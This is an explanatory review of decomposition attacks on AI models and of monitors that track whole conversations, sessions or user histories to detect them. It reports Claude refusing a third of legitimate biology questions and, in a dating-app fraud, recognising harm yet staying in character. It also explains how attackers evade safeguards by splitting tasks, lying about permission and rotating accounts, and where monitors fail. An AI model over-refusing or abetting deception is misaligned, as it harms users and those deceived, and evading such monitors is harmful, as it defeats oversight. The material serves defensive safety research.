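Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case allows a rough comparison of whole and split requests. An Iranian user, or group of users, was building malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development jobs and spread it over later, smaller sessions.

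This is the strongest sign in any of the real cases that splitting itself made a difference, because the attacker and the goal stayed the same. But it was not an experiment, Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, and the attacker may also have dropped the most dangerous parts of the work.

A monitor that kept a longer history of the user's requests could also have made use of the early refusals. A request for a login page is ordinary, but it is more suspicious from someone who has just asked for a way to steal passwords. The monitor would have had to track the user across the 16 single-user organisations they worked through, however.

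In a second case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members split the work so that no single session revealed their full intent, and they hid what the software was for. Safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. Guidance software has much in common with the software that flies civilian drones, and the group was adapting an open-source autopilot, so false descriptions and small tasks would each have made the other more effective. Anthropic does not say how much each contributed. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong. A monitor that read the sessions together could have connected that question with the earlier work on guidance and flight control.

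When two units that Anthropic links to Iran's domestic security forces asked Claude to profile people and write propaganda, it refused the explicit requests, but it was much more willing to write surveillance software. One result was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-time lookup tool, that collected the identities of social media users. Even when nobody deliberately splits up a task, a model that judges each programming request by its text is likely to miss what the finished program will do.

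### Requests that anyone might make

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said that while planning the attack he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

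No public evidence suggests that the soldier split up his questions to avoid a refusal. He may have asked each one as it occurred to him. He could probably have found most of the answers with a web search, so the case is weak evidence of uplift, meaning how much more of a harmful task someone completes with a model's help. A monitor that read his whole history would have found questions about explosives, ammunition and fireworks, which are more suspicious together than any one of them is alone. But many gun owners and soldiers have the same interests, and a company that reported them all to the police would be wrong nearly every time.

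The fraudulent job applications that OpenAI reported in 2025 would have been easier to recognise. The people behind them used ChatGPT to write CVs and cover letters for invented applicants and to come up with excuses for avoiding video calls. The activity resembled known North Korean schemes to place remote workers in foreign companies. Few honest applicants apply under several names or need such excuses, so the account history would have been far more informative than a single cover letter, although a careers adviser also writes CVs for many people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean employment fraud that used Claude.

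In a case from the 2026 report, a procurement manager in Moscow was using Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic describes the requests, for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude help with briefings for a superior, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Reading one of those briefings alongside the requests for quotes would have made the purpose of the requests clear.

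Even the full text of a conversation may not reveal that it is part of a fraud. A Chinese company used Claude to play the people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as having only human members. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic found that the fraud was not visible in any single exchange. In a few cases Claude recognised harm to the person in its written reasoning but stayed in character. The company had also used Claude to build the apps, so a monitor that linked the programming work to the conversations might have uncovered the deception.

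Each of these conversations could do harm on its own, unlike the separate answers in a decomposition attack. They looked innocent because of what Claude's instructions left out.

Biology cases are harder still, because seeing more of a user's activity may not make their purpose any clearer. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have helped either medicine or weapons development. The company does not claim that the scientists in its published biology cases intended harm. It concluded that content filters cannot settle such cases and that it also needs information about accounts and institutions. Even when that information identifies the user, it may not reveal their purpose.

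### Which cases come to light

All of these cases are known because something went wrong for the attacker. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse draws on 832 accounts that its automated safeguards or investigators found and the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The September 2026 report is more selective. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. Talos could read only the logs that people had carelessly left behind.

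An attacker who splits a task successfully gives the provider less to notice. If the attacker also works slowly through unconnected accounts, the provider may never see a pattern. Detected cases therefore probably overrepresent attackers who were fast, persistent or open about their aims. Saade's puzzle about the espionage campaign suggests the same, since a group that cared more about secrecy could have run a model on its own computers.

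Outside information sometimes reveals a harmful goal that the prompts alone do not. Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Most of the text the operator produced with Claude had looked like a local journalist's work. The soldier's questions to ChatGPT became public only because the police investigated an explosion.

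The bias makes it impossible to estimate from these cases how often splitting succeeds. It may also make false claims of permission seem more important than they are, because investigators can see a lie in the log, while a well-split task may leave only ordinary questions there.

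## Monitors that read a whole conversation or agent session

In several of the real cases, the full conversation made the harmful purpose clearer than any single request did. Researchers have built monitors that read the whole conversation or session, and have measured how many attacks the monitors stop, how early they act and how many innocent users they interrupt.

### What tests of single requests miss

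Tests of whether an agent will assist with a crime often give it the whole harmful task in one message. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with STING, an automated tester that pursues the same goal over several messages and adapts to the agent's replies. The comparison uses 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. The agent's score, out of 100, rises as it satisfies more of the benchmark's checks, such as using the right tools in the right order.

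| Agent's model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

Three of the five models scored about twice as high over several messages as with a single message. Gemini 3 Flash was the most helpful to criminals in the single-message test but ranked third in the longer one.

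The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of spreading a task out. STING tried up to ten plans for each prompt and kept the best score, while the single message got one attempt. STING also gave its imaginary user an innocent-seeming identity, so its results reflect both splitting and lying, which most of the real attacks also combined.

Filters for single messages made little difference. One that checked each of the user's messages lowered Qwen3-Next's score in English by 3.8%, and OpenAI's moderation service, which also checked the replies, lowered it by 12.5%. Adding a safety instruction to the agent's own prompt lowered the score by 38.9%, but also caused a 5.7% drop on innocent tasks. The instruction may have worked better than the filters because the agent already had access to the whole conversation.

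### Suspicion that builds up

A sequential monitor rereads the history whenever something new arrives. Suppose parents have told a household assistant not to help their children find hidden birthday presents. A child asks how to peel sticky tape off paper without tearing it. The monitor considers possible purposes, such as saving the paper for a craft project, and gives the conversation a suspicion score of 1 out of 10. The child then asks when both parents will be out on Saturday. Reading the two questions together, the monitor raises the score to 4. Finally, the child asks where Tuesday's parcel is. The score rises to 9, above the threshold of 7, so the service withholds the answer.

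A child wrapping a present for a parent might also ask the first two questions, so a monitor that ended the conversation after the second would sometimes stop a child with a harmless purpose.

Pramod and colleagues distinguish this situation from direct harm, in which at least one message achieves a harmful goal by itself and a monitor needs no history to recognise it. For a split task, they express the difference in probabilities, where h is the harmful goal, $m_t$ the current message and $\tau_{t-1}$ the record before it:

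$$P(h \mid m_t) \approx 0 \quad \text{but} \quad P(h \mid \tau_{t-1}, m_t) \to 1.$$

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed sequential monitors for split tasks in 2025. They also built DecomposedHarm, the source of Pramod and colleagues' 582 harmful tasks. It contains harmful tasks for agents, each rewritten as a series of innocent-looking requests that people checked. The monitors are ordinary language models given a written instruction, and they read the user's requests but not the assistant's replies. One version lists up to five guesses about the user's goal, estimates how likely each is to be harmful, and uses the highest estimate as its score.

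Pramod and colleagues tested nine of these instructions on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 27B. With the simplest instruction, Gemma flagged 94% of harmful sessions at a false alarm rate of at most 10%. Instructions that included worked examples of split tasks did worse. Given these, Gemma gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of innocent sessions, so no threshold could keep the false alarm rate within that limit.

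Pramod and colleagues compared monitoring with and without the session history on nine models, and the history helped on all nine. Their sequential monitor on Gemma flagged 96% of harmful sessions, compared with 78% for a monitor that read only the agent's current message. But 78% is surprisingly high for a monitor with no memory. In many of these sessions the agent sends fraudulent emails or logs in to other people's accounts, which looks bad even without context. Both monitors would probably catch fewer harmful sessions if every step were ordinary.

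### Blocking the answer that completes the task

A monitor that reads only the requests can't be used to judge how much the user has learned. If the household assistant was about to reply that it didn't know where the parcel was, the service could safely have let the answer through. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TurnGate, a monitor that also reads the assistant's replies. After each request, the assistant drafts an answer. TurnGate reads the draft along with the whole conversation, then either releases the draft or replaces it with a refusal and ends the conversation.

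TurnGate aims to block the first answer that would give the user enough information to achieve the harmful goal g. Shen and colleagues define this turn as

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\},$$

where $x_t$ is the conversation so far with the new request and the draft answer, and Suff equals 1 if this information would be enough for a capable person. If the information is never enough, $t^*$ is infinite. By assuming a capable attacker, the definition leaves out the difficulty of putting the pieces together, which limited many of the criminals in the Talos logs.

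To get training data, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, adapting its questions to the answers it received. They kept the conversations in which it succeeded and marked $t^*$ in each. The same program also pursued 400 innocent goals with similar technical vocabulary. Each goal had 20 conversations, for a total of 16,000. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to block at $t^*$, with penalties for missing an attack, blocking too early or stopping an innocent user.

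The table compares TurnGate with the 2025 sequential monitor running on three models, and with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Monitor | Innocent conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked at $t^*$ | Attacks blocked earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| Sequential, GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| Sequential, GPT-OSS-120B | 29.8% | 46.8% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
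| Sequential, Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 83.1% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of attacks before the attacker had enough information. In half of these cases it acted early. This does no harm when the user is an attacker, but it could also stop an innocent person whose conversation had been the same up to that point.

TurnGate blocked one in six innocent conversations. Shen and colleagues chose innocent conversations that resembled the attacks, so the rate would probably be much lower among all users, though perhaps not among chemists and security researchers. The test conversations came from only about 60 harmful and 60 innocent goals, so these percentages are less precise than you would expect from thousands of conversations.

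Llama Guard 3 missed nearly every attack even though it received the whole conversation and the draft answer, so giving a monitor the history isn't enough. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, flagged 83% of the harmful agent sessions in one test by Pramod and colleagues. But they had lowered its threshold until it flagged up to 10% of innocent sessions, whereas Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.2%. The agent sessions also contained openly harmful actions, which probably made them easier to flag.

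TurnGate performed worse outside its training conditions. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. When Shen and colleagues let the automated attacker respond to blocks and try again, the attacker succeeded 26% of the time with the fewest attempts allowed and just under 68% with the most.

A monitor can also warn the assistant instead of ending the conversation. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a monitor, trained on human-labelled conversations, that alerts the assistant to possible hidden intent. The monitor reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 51.2%. A mistaken warning may inconvenience an innocent user less than a mistaken block, because the assistant can still answer.

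### Losing track in long sessions

An agent may work for hours and leave a far longer record than a chat. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested whether monitors can still find a harmful act in such a record. In their scenario, an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The researchers inserted one of four violations:

- a payment to a misspelt address
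- a payment to the wrong person
- three payments of $3,100 in place of a single prohibited payment of $9,500
- spending from a budget that the user had ruled out

Yang and colleagues lengthened the records with harmless email and file searches, so that the longest had more than 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Each harmful record had a matching innocent version without the violation. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, rated the records for suspicion from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the "suspicion gap", the average score of the harmful records minus that of the innocent ones.

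For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap fell to almost zero in the longest records. The decline was sharpest for the misspelt address and the split payment, while the other two violations were hard to detect at any length. Some monitors gave innocent records higher scores than harmful ones. Yang and colleagues think models that lose track of the facts score records on general suspicion instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the question about split payments as a request to help with money laundering and refused to assess at least 80% of those records at every length.

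The researchers improved the results by having one model turn the record into a neutral list of relevant facts and a second model judge only that list. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 points for most violations, even in the longest records. But the neutral wording sometimes hid what was wrong with the split payments, and the weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, improved little on the more complex violations.

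Yang and colleagues also wrote a separate instruction for each violation, telling the first model which facts to collect. A company usually won't know in advance what an agent might do wrong. The suspicion gap is also a difference between averages, so it doesn't show how many innocent sessions would trigger an alarm.

### When the alarm should come

In DecomposedHarm, a monitor got credit for any alarm at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so it could score well by raising the alarm at the first message. Pramod and colleagues instead give credit only if the first alarm falls within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal.

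In the earlier fraudulent-email example, the window runs from step 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, to step 68, when it sends out the stolen data. By this standard, an alarm at the drafting stage is too early, because a draft hasn't harmed anyone, and an alarm at step 71 is too late. The median window for split tasks is ten messages long.

The benchmark also has a harder set, in which an unrelated innocent request has a 50% chance of appearing between any two harmful ones. The added requests lengthened the average harmful record from 30 messages to 42 but reduced the share that Gemma's monitors flagged by only one to five percentage points. These records are still much shorter than the longest ones in *Paranoid Monitors*, so the result doesn't show that monitors work well on long sessions.

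The table gives results for Gemma on the ordinary and harder sets together, with a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions flagged | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything, judges the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| One model picks out quotations, another judges them | 93% | 50% |

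The sequential monitor that judged the tasks together found more harmful sessions than the other monitors, but its alarms had the worst timing. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, and late alarms were rare.

The timing scores understate the monitors' performance. The sequential monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which earns no credit even though it is a good moment for a company to step in. When Pramod and colleagues counted only alarms on the agent's own messages, the sequential monitor's score rose from 17% to 41%. Of the 21 early alarms they examined from three monitors, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting the fraudulent message or collecting information about a private person. A company might well want to stop an agent at that point.

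However, Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same sessions on which they measured the results. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered Gemma's timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average. The data are also artificial. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. Claude Opus 5 marked where harm began, and when a third model repeated this for 40 records, it chose the same message in only 27.

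Monitors also flagged sessions in which the agent refused to do harm. Pramod and colleagues edited copies of the sessions so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies because of earlier steps. The monitor that judged the tasks together usually gave the refusal itself a score of at least 8 out of 10. Such an alarm is a poor reason to halt a session in which the agent has already refused, but it could help a company decide whether to watch an account, as with the Iranian user whose openly malicious requests Claude mostly refused.

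### The costs of stopping early and waiting

A false alarm rate of 10% is useful for comparing monitors, but few companies could accept it. In the earlier example, a service has ten million users, ten of whom are attackers. If each user has one session, a monitor with the best detection rate in the table would catch nine or ten of the attackers and flag about a million innocent sessions. The company couldn't have people review them all, and stopping them automatically would ruin a lot of legitimate work.

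Raising the threshold doesn't always fix a high false alarm rate, because some monitors give the maximum score to many innocent sessions. Pramod and colleagues tested three Gemma monitors on split tasks and on another attack, in which harmful instructions arrive through a tool. In five of the six combinations of monitor and attack, no threshold brought the false alarm rate down to 2%.

A company can avoid some false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but the attacker may meanwhile get some of the pieces or do part of the damage. An agent can't take back stolen data it has already sent. *THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that judges each answer after the user has received it and uses the result at the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful answer rarely completes the harm. That is often true early in a conversation, but if the latest answer supplies the missing piece, the monitor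 acts too late.

TurnGate avoids this by checking each answer before releasing it. Shen and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible because the monitor is small. But the monitor needs the finished draft, and chatbots normally display an answer while they are writing it. Sun and colleagues point out that the service must either hold the text back, which makes the user wait longer for the first word, or show text that it cannot take back if the monitor later blocks the answer.

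Rereading the history also costs money. A monitor that judges messages separately reads each one once. If a session has N messages of L tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything at each message processes

$$L(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{LN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens instead of LN. For 30 messages, that is 15.5 times as much reading. The company can save money by running the monitor only on the agent's messages or by using a small model. With Qwen3.5 2B, one of the smallest models that Pramod and colleagues tested, the sequential monitor still flagged 88% of harmful sessions in the ordinary set.

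### One visible history

In all these experiments, the monitor can read every piece of the harmful task in a single record. Sun and colleagues observe that the successes of DecomposedHarm, TurnGate and *Paranoid Monitors* depend on this. A user who spreads the requests over separate conversations or accounts leaves no such record.

The same problem arises when one agent divides a task among several others. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent that hands out the work, because its record contains every request. This works if the company runs that agent, but in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported, the hackers used their own software to distribute tasks to the Claude agents.

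## Monitors that read a user's whole history: the BSD benchmark

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by opening a new conversation for each piece of a task. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit for stealing passwords and an improvised incendiary weapon, and gave the pieces to nine models in 1,080 runs. An attempt succeeded if the combined output met at least half the items on a marking scheme. The success rate was 18.7% when all the pieces were in one prompt, 26% when they were sent one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each piece had its own session. Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

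If the sessions all belong to one account, the company still holds every piece of the task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to test whether a monitor can use that longer history. Their paper, which first appeared in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* and was later revised, measures how much splitting a task helps an attacker and how easily a company can detect it.

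### Questions that only a protected model can answer

BSD measures uplift with questions that have known answers. Let W be a weak model without safeguards, which plays the attacker, and S a strong model that refuses harmful requests. Then

$$\text{uplift} = \text{Acc}(W + S) - \text{Acc}(W),$$

where Acc(W) is the share of questions that W answers correctly alone, and Acc(W + S) is the share it answers correctly after putting sub-questions to S. For example, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B answered 34% of the biology questions alone and 71% with GPT-5's help, an uplift of 37 percentage points.

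As in the hacking experiments, this difference measures misuse only if safe models refuse the questions, a weak model can't answer them alone, and a strong model that doesn't refuse can answer them. Otherwise the attacker would have no need to split the question, or nothing to gain from S.

Few existing tests contain such questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried difficult mathematics problems and standard jailbreak prompts and found none that were both hard enough and reliably refused. Models don't refuse mathematics, and many jailbreak tests cover things that anyone can find on the web. WMDP, the test that Glukhov and colleagues used, is also unsuitable because strong models answer its questions when asked directly.

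The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 write new multiple-choice questions, starting from WMDP's biology questions, and filtered them for correctness, harmfulness and difficulty. For correctness, strong models had to agree on the answer. The first round produced 3,000 candidates, of which 15 passed. The researchers then identified ten potentially harmful topics that those questions had missed and generated more. Another 2,000 candidates yielded 26 questions, and a final 2,500 yielded 16. Removing the seven most similar questions left 50. These three rounds total 7,500 candidates, but the paper also gives a figure of 4,800. By either count, about 1% or less of the candidates survived.

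The yield is low because a strong model that tries to write dangerous and difficult questions mostly writes ones that a safe model will answer, that a small model can already handle, or that have no agreed answer. Many tests of "harmful" requests probably contain a lot of such questions, and refusing to answer them prevents very little harm.

### How much the attacker gains

When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. Two versions of the decomposition attack, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker, raised this to 45.3% and 50.6%.

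The rise from 1.3% overstates the attack's power, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. The uplift formula uses a fairer baseline, the attacker's own score. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 27.6% and 33.2% when it answered its own sub-questions without a strong model, and GPT-5 added between 12 and 23 points to that. This is a substantial gain on questions that GPT-5 was supposed to refuse, but the attacker still got about half of them wrong.

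In another test, with Mixtral-8x22B as the attacker and GPT-4.1 as the strong model, accuracy on the refused questions rose with the number of sub-questions. This helps the defender, because an attacker who wants a better answer has to leave more requests in the account's history.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues compared decomposition with four established jailbreaks, each limited to 12 calls to the protected model. Decomposition beat all four on GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5, but one of them did slightly better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Decomposition's gains were smaller on a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions. The researchers attribute this partly to the models refusing fewer of those questions in the first place.

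The gain also depends on which model the attacker already has. The researchers repeated the biology test with four much larger open-weight models, using six sub-questions per question.

| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Llama and Kimi scored poorly alone partly because they refused some questions. An attacker can remove an open model's refusals with a modest amount of further training, so part of their uplift came from getting past refusals, which the attacker could have done without GPT-5. The two Qwen models better indicate how much knowledge the strong model supplied. GPT-5 added 10 points to one and nothing to the other, while Gemini 2.5 added 20 and 12.

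The table also shows how quickly a test like this becomes outdated. The researchers chose questions that were too hard for Qwen2.5-7B, but a larger model from the same family could answer two thirds of them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that a protected model can still help an attacker who has an equally good one, for instance because the company runs it on faster hardware. Someone who can produce only one token per second at home would benefit greatly from a service that produces a hundred. The uplift formula doesn't include this benefit because it counts only correct answers, not the time they took.

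### From suspicious requests to suspicious users

The researchers first tested a filter that judged each request alone. The harmful requests were sub-questions made from BSD questions and the innocent ones were sub-questions made from WMDP questions, so a filter couldn't succeed just by noticing that someone had split a question. The researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a random harmful request a higher suspicion score than a random innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

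Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier that later missed nearly every attack in the TurnGate tests, had an AUC of 0.60 on decomposed requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The classifier would probably do worse in real use, because the same small model wrote the attacks in both the training and the test examples, while a company would have to train on the attacks it happened to catch.

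The researchers then built a monitor that judges users instead of individual requests. For each user, it keeps a buffer of up to 30 past requests that the trained filter scored as most suspicious. When a new request arrives, a second classifier reads the buffer and labels the user as harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the service refuses all of the user's requests from then on. The classifier can read only a limited amount of text, so keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones allows an important request from months ago to stay in the buffer.

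With Llama-3-70B as the second classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, a smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A user's history seems to help mainly when the classifier can reason well enough to work out what the requests have in common.

Ordinary requests mixed in with the harmful ones weaken detection. At a setting that caught 90% of attackers, 81% to 87% of the buffer monitor's flags were wrong.

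The buffer also works only if the harmful requests, taken individually, look a little more suspicious on average than most innocent ones. A good decomposition attack would violate that assumption. If piece A looks exactly like everyone else's request for A, it gets a low score, and the monitor may have discarded it by the time the user asks for B and C.

Isak and Dressman tried to fix this by keeping an inventory. In their system, experts first list the components that each known type of attack needs. A model then reads the assistant's outputs in each session and records which components the user obtained, as a row of ones and zeros. If $v_j$ is the row for session j, the user's inventory after n sessions is

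$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where the symbol ∨ means "or". The user has a component if at least one session supplied it. For someone who obtained A in January and C in March, V is (1, 0, 1), and the system records two of the three components. It flags a user who has more than a chosen fraction of any attack's components, and it never needs to decide whether a request for A was suspicious when it was made.

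In a test with 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. One that read a user's 20 most suspicious messages, much like the BSD buffer, caught 72.0%, and the inventory caught 75.0%. Nearly all the improvement came from looking across sessions. The inventory caught only a few more attacks than the detector that read 20 messages, but it has the practical advantage of showing a human reviewer exactly which components a user has collected.

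However, the inventory can't detect an attack that no expert has listed. It also ignores the user's stated purpose, which Isak and Dressman consider too easy to fake. This protects it against the false claims of permission that worked so well in the Talos logs, but means it may also flag professional security testers.

### One attacker in 100,000 users

Isak and Dressman tested their 20-message detector on a deliberately balanced mix of attacks and innocent cases, and 94.5% of its flags were correct. But attackers are very rare on a real service, where even a small false alarm rate can produce far more wrong flags than right ones.

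Suppose a service has ten million users, and one in 100,000 is an attacker. A monitor catches 90% of attackers and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It will flag 90 of the 100 attackers, along with about 100,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in 1,100 is right. In general, if p is the share of users who are attackers, r the share of attackers the monitor catches and f the false alarm rate, then

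$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

Catching more attackers barely helps here. Even if the monitor caught all of them, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would instead raise this to about one in 12. The same formula shows that the 94.5% is a poor guide to performance outside the test. If half the test cases were attacks, the detector's false alarm rate was about 4%. At that rate, with one attacker in 100,000 users, only about one in 5,800 of its flags would be correct.

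Pramod and colleagues report how many attacks a monitor catches at a fixed false alarm rate. They avoid the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, because it changes with the proportion of harmful cases in the test.

A false alarm rate of 1% is a reasonable assumption for current monitors. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on hacking tasks hidden among 100 times as many innocent conversations. The monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused a request in 1.47% of the innocent conversations. At the same false alarm rate, a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught at most 55%. Looking across conversations clearly helped, but neither monitor came close to the low false alarm rate that a large service would need for most of its flags to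 be right.

The assumed share of attackers may be too high. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is closer to one in a million than one in 100,000. Some of those who asked may just have been curious or testing the model. But they asked openly, and nobody knows how many others split their requests.

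### What to do with a flag

With so many false alarms, a company can't treat every flag as proof of wrongdoing. It can use the monitor to choose which accounts to examine more closely, or make the first consequence mild. According to the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so a wrongly flagged user is refused some answers but keeps the account.

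OpenAI also uses escalating penalties for organisations that build products on GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. The delay gives an innocent business time to find out which of its customers is responsible, but an attacker also keeps access during that time.

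How long a company can safely wait before acting depends on how long the harmful project takes. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, reports that OpenAI worked with experts to map how someone might misuse its models in biology. They concluded that making a biological weapon would require weeks or months of sustained use, so the company looks for prolonged patterns. A longer history should help to exclude people who were briefly curious, but it is less useful for excluding working biologists, who ask about the same subjects every week.

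Some AI models may already refuse many legitimate questions from biologists. On a set of legitimate biology questions used to measure unnecessary refusals, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. The questions are not typical of biologists' everyday use, but the results suggest that even a milder response to flags can deprive specialists of legitimate answers if the basic safeguards are strict and the monitor often flags the same people.

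### How far the results carry

BSD has only 50 biology questions, each worth two percentage points, so the difference between the two versions of the attack on GPT-5 is less than three questions. The results are much better evidence that decomposition works than of which version works best or which of two similar models is safer.

The multiple-choice format helps the attacker here, as it did in the earlier experiment with WMDP. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) warns that a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without the ability they are meant to test. In the BSD examples, the attacking model often asks about the listed options one by one, then eliminates those that don't fit.

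Some of the answers marked correct may be wrong, because the researchers relied on agreement among models. Models can share a mistake, especially on obscure questions that one of them wrote. If GPT-5 makes the same mistake, the attacker gets credit for a wrong answer. The agreement filter also favours questions that strong models easily answer consistently, so their help may look more reliable than it would be on a real problem.

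The detection results may not carry over to real attackers, because the researchers assembled their simulated users by drawing requests from a pool, with histories of up to 400 requests. If half the requests in one of the longest histories were harmful, they would cover many separate harmful questions, since each question produces only a few sub-questions. A real attacker might pursue one goal, which could give the monitor fewer clues, or might work on it for months, which could give it more. The AUC also measures only how well the monitor separates harmful users from innocent ones, not whether it would flag attackers before they got the last answer they needed.

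Most of the models are now old as well. Newer models would probably make better use of a history than Llama-3-70B did as the classifier, and write less conspicuous sub-questions than Qwen2.5-7B did as the attacker, but it's hard to say which side would benefit more. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could evade even a good classifier by rotating between accounts.

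## When requests cannot be linked: a proof and its test

An attacker who opens a new account for each piece of a task leaves no user history to monitor. The service still has a record of every request, and a good enough monitor might find the pieces there. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun and colleagues work out the most any such monitor could achieve, then test ten policies against that limit.

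### Two ways to group the same requests

Their theory is based on the difference between requests that a service can connect and requests whose answers reach the same party. They call a set of connected requests a linkable group, and one or more people who pool their answers an access coalition. A harmful task succeeds when a single coalition has received every piece the task needs, regardless of how many linkable groups the requests fall into.

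When AI access is resold, an account may not correspond to one person. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes resellers who forward their customers' requests to American AI companies. Some divide one $200 subscription among several customers, who then look like a single busy user. Okta, an identity-management company, examined a reseller that had 881 users and sent each request through one of a pool of accounts, so one customer's requests could reach the AI company from several accounts.

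### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose three new accounts ask for pieces A, B and C, one piece each, and nobody else asks for any of them.

1. In the first world, one person owns all three accounts and combines the answers. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who never share anything.
2. The wording, timing, order and account details of the requests are the same in both worlds. Only what happens to the answers outside the service differs.
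3. When the first request arrives, the monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. If it makes random choices, assume that the random numbers are also the same.
4. The record before the second request is therefore identical too, including the first decision. The monitor again decides alike in both worlds, and the same reasoning applies to the third request.
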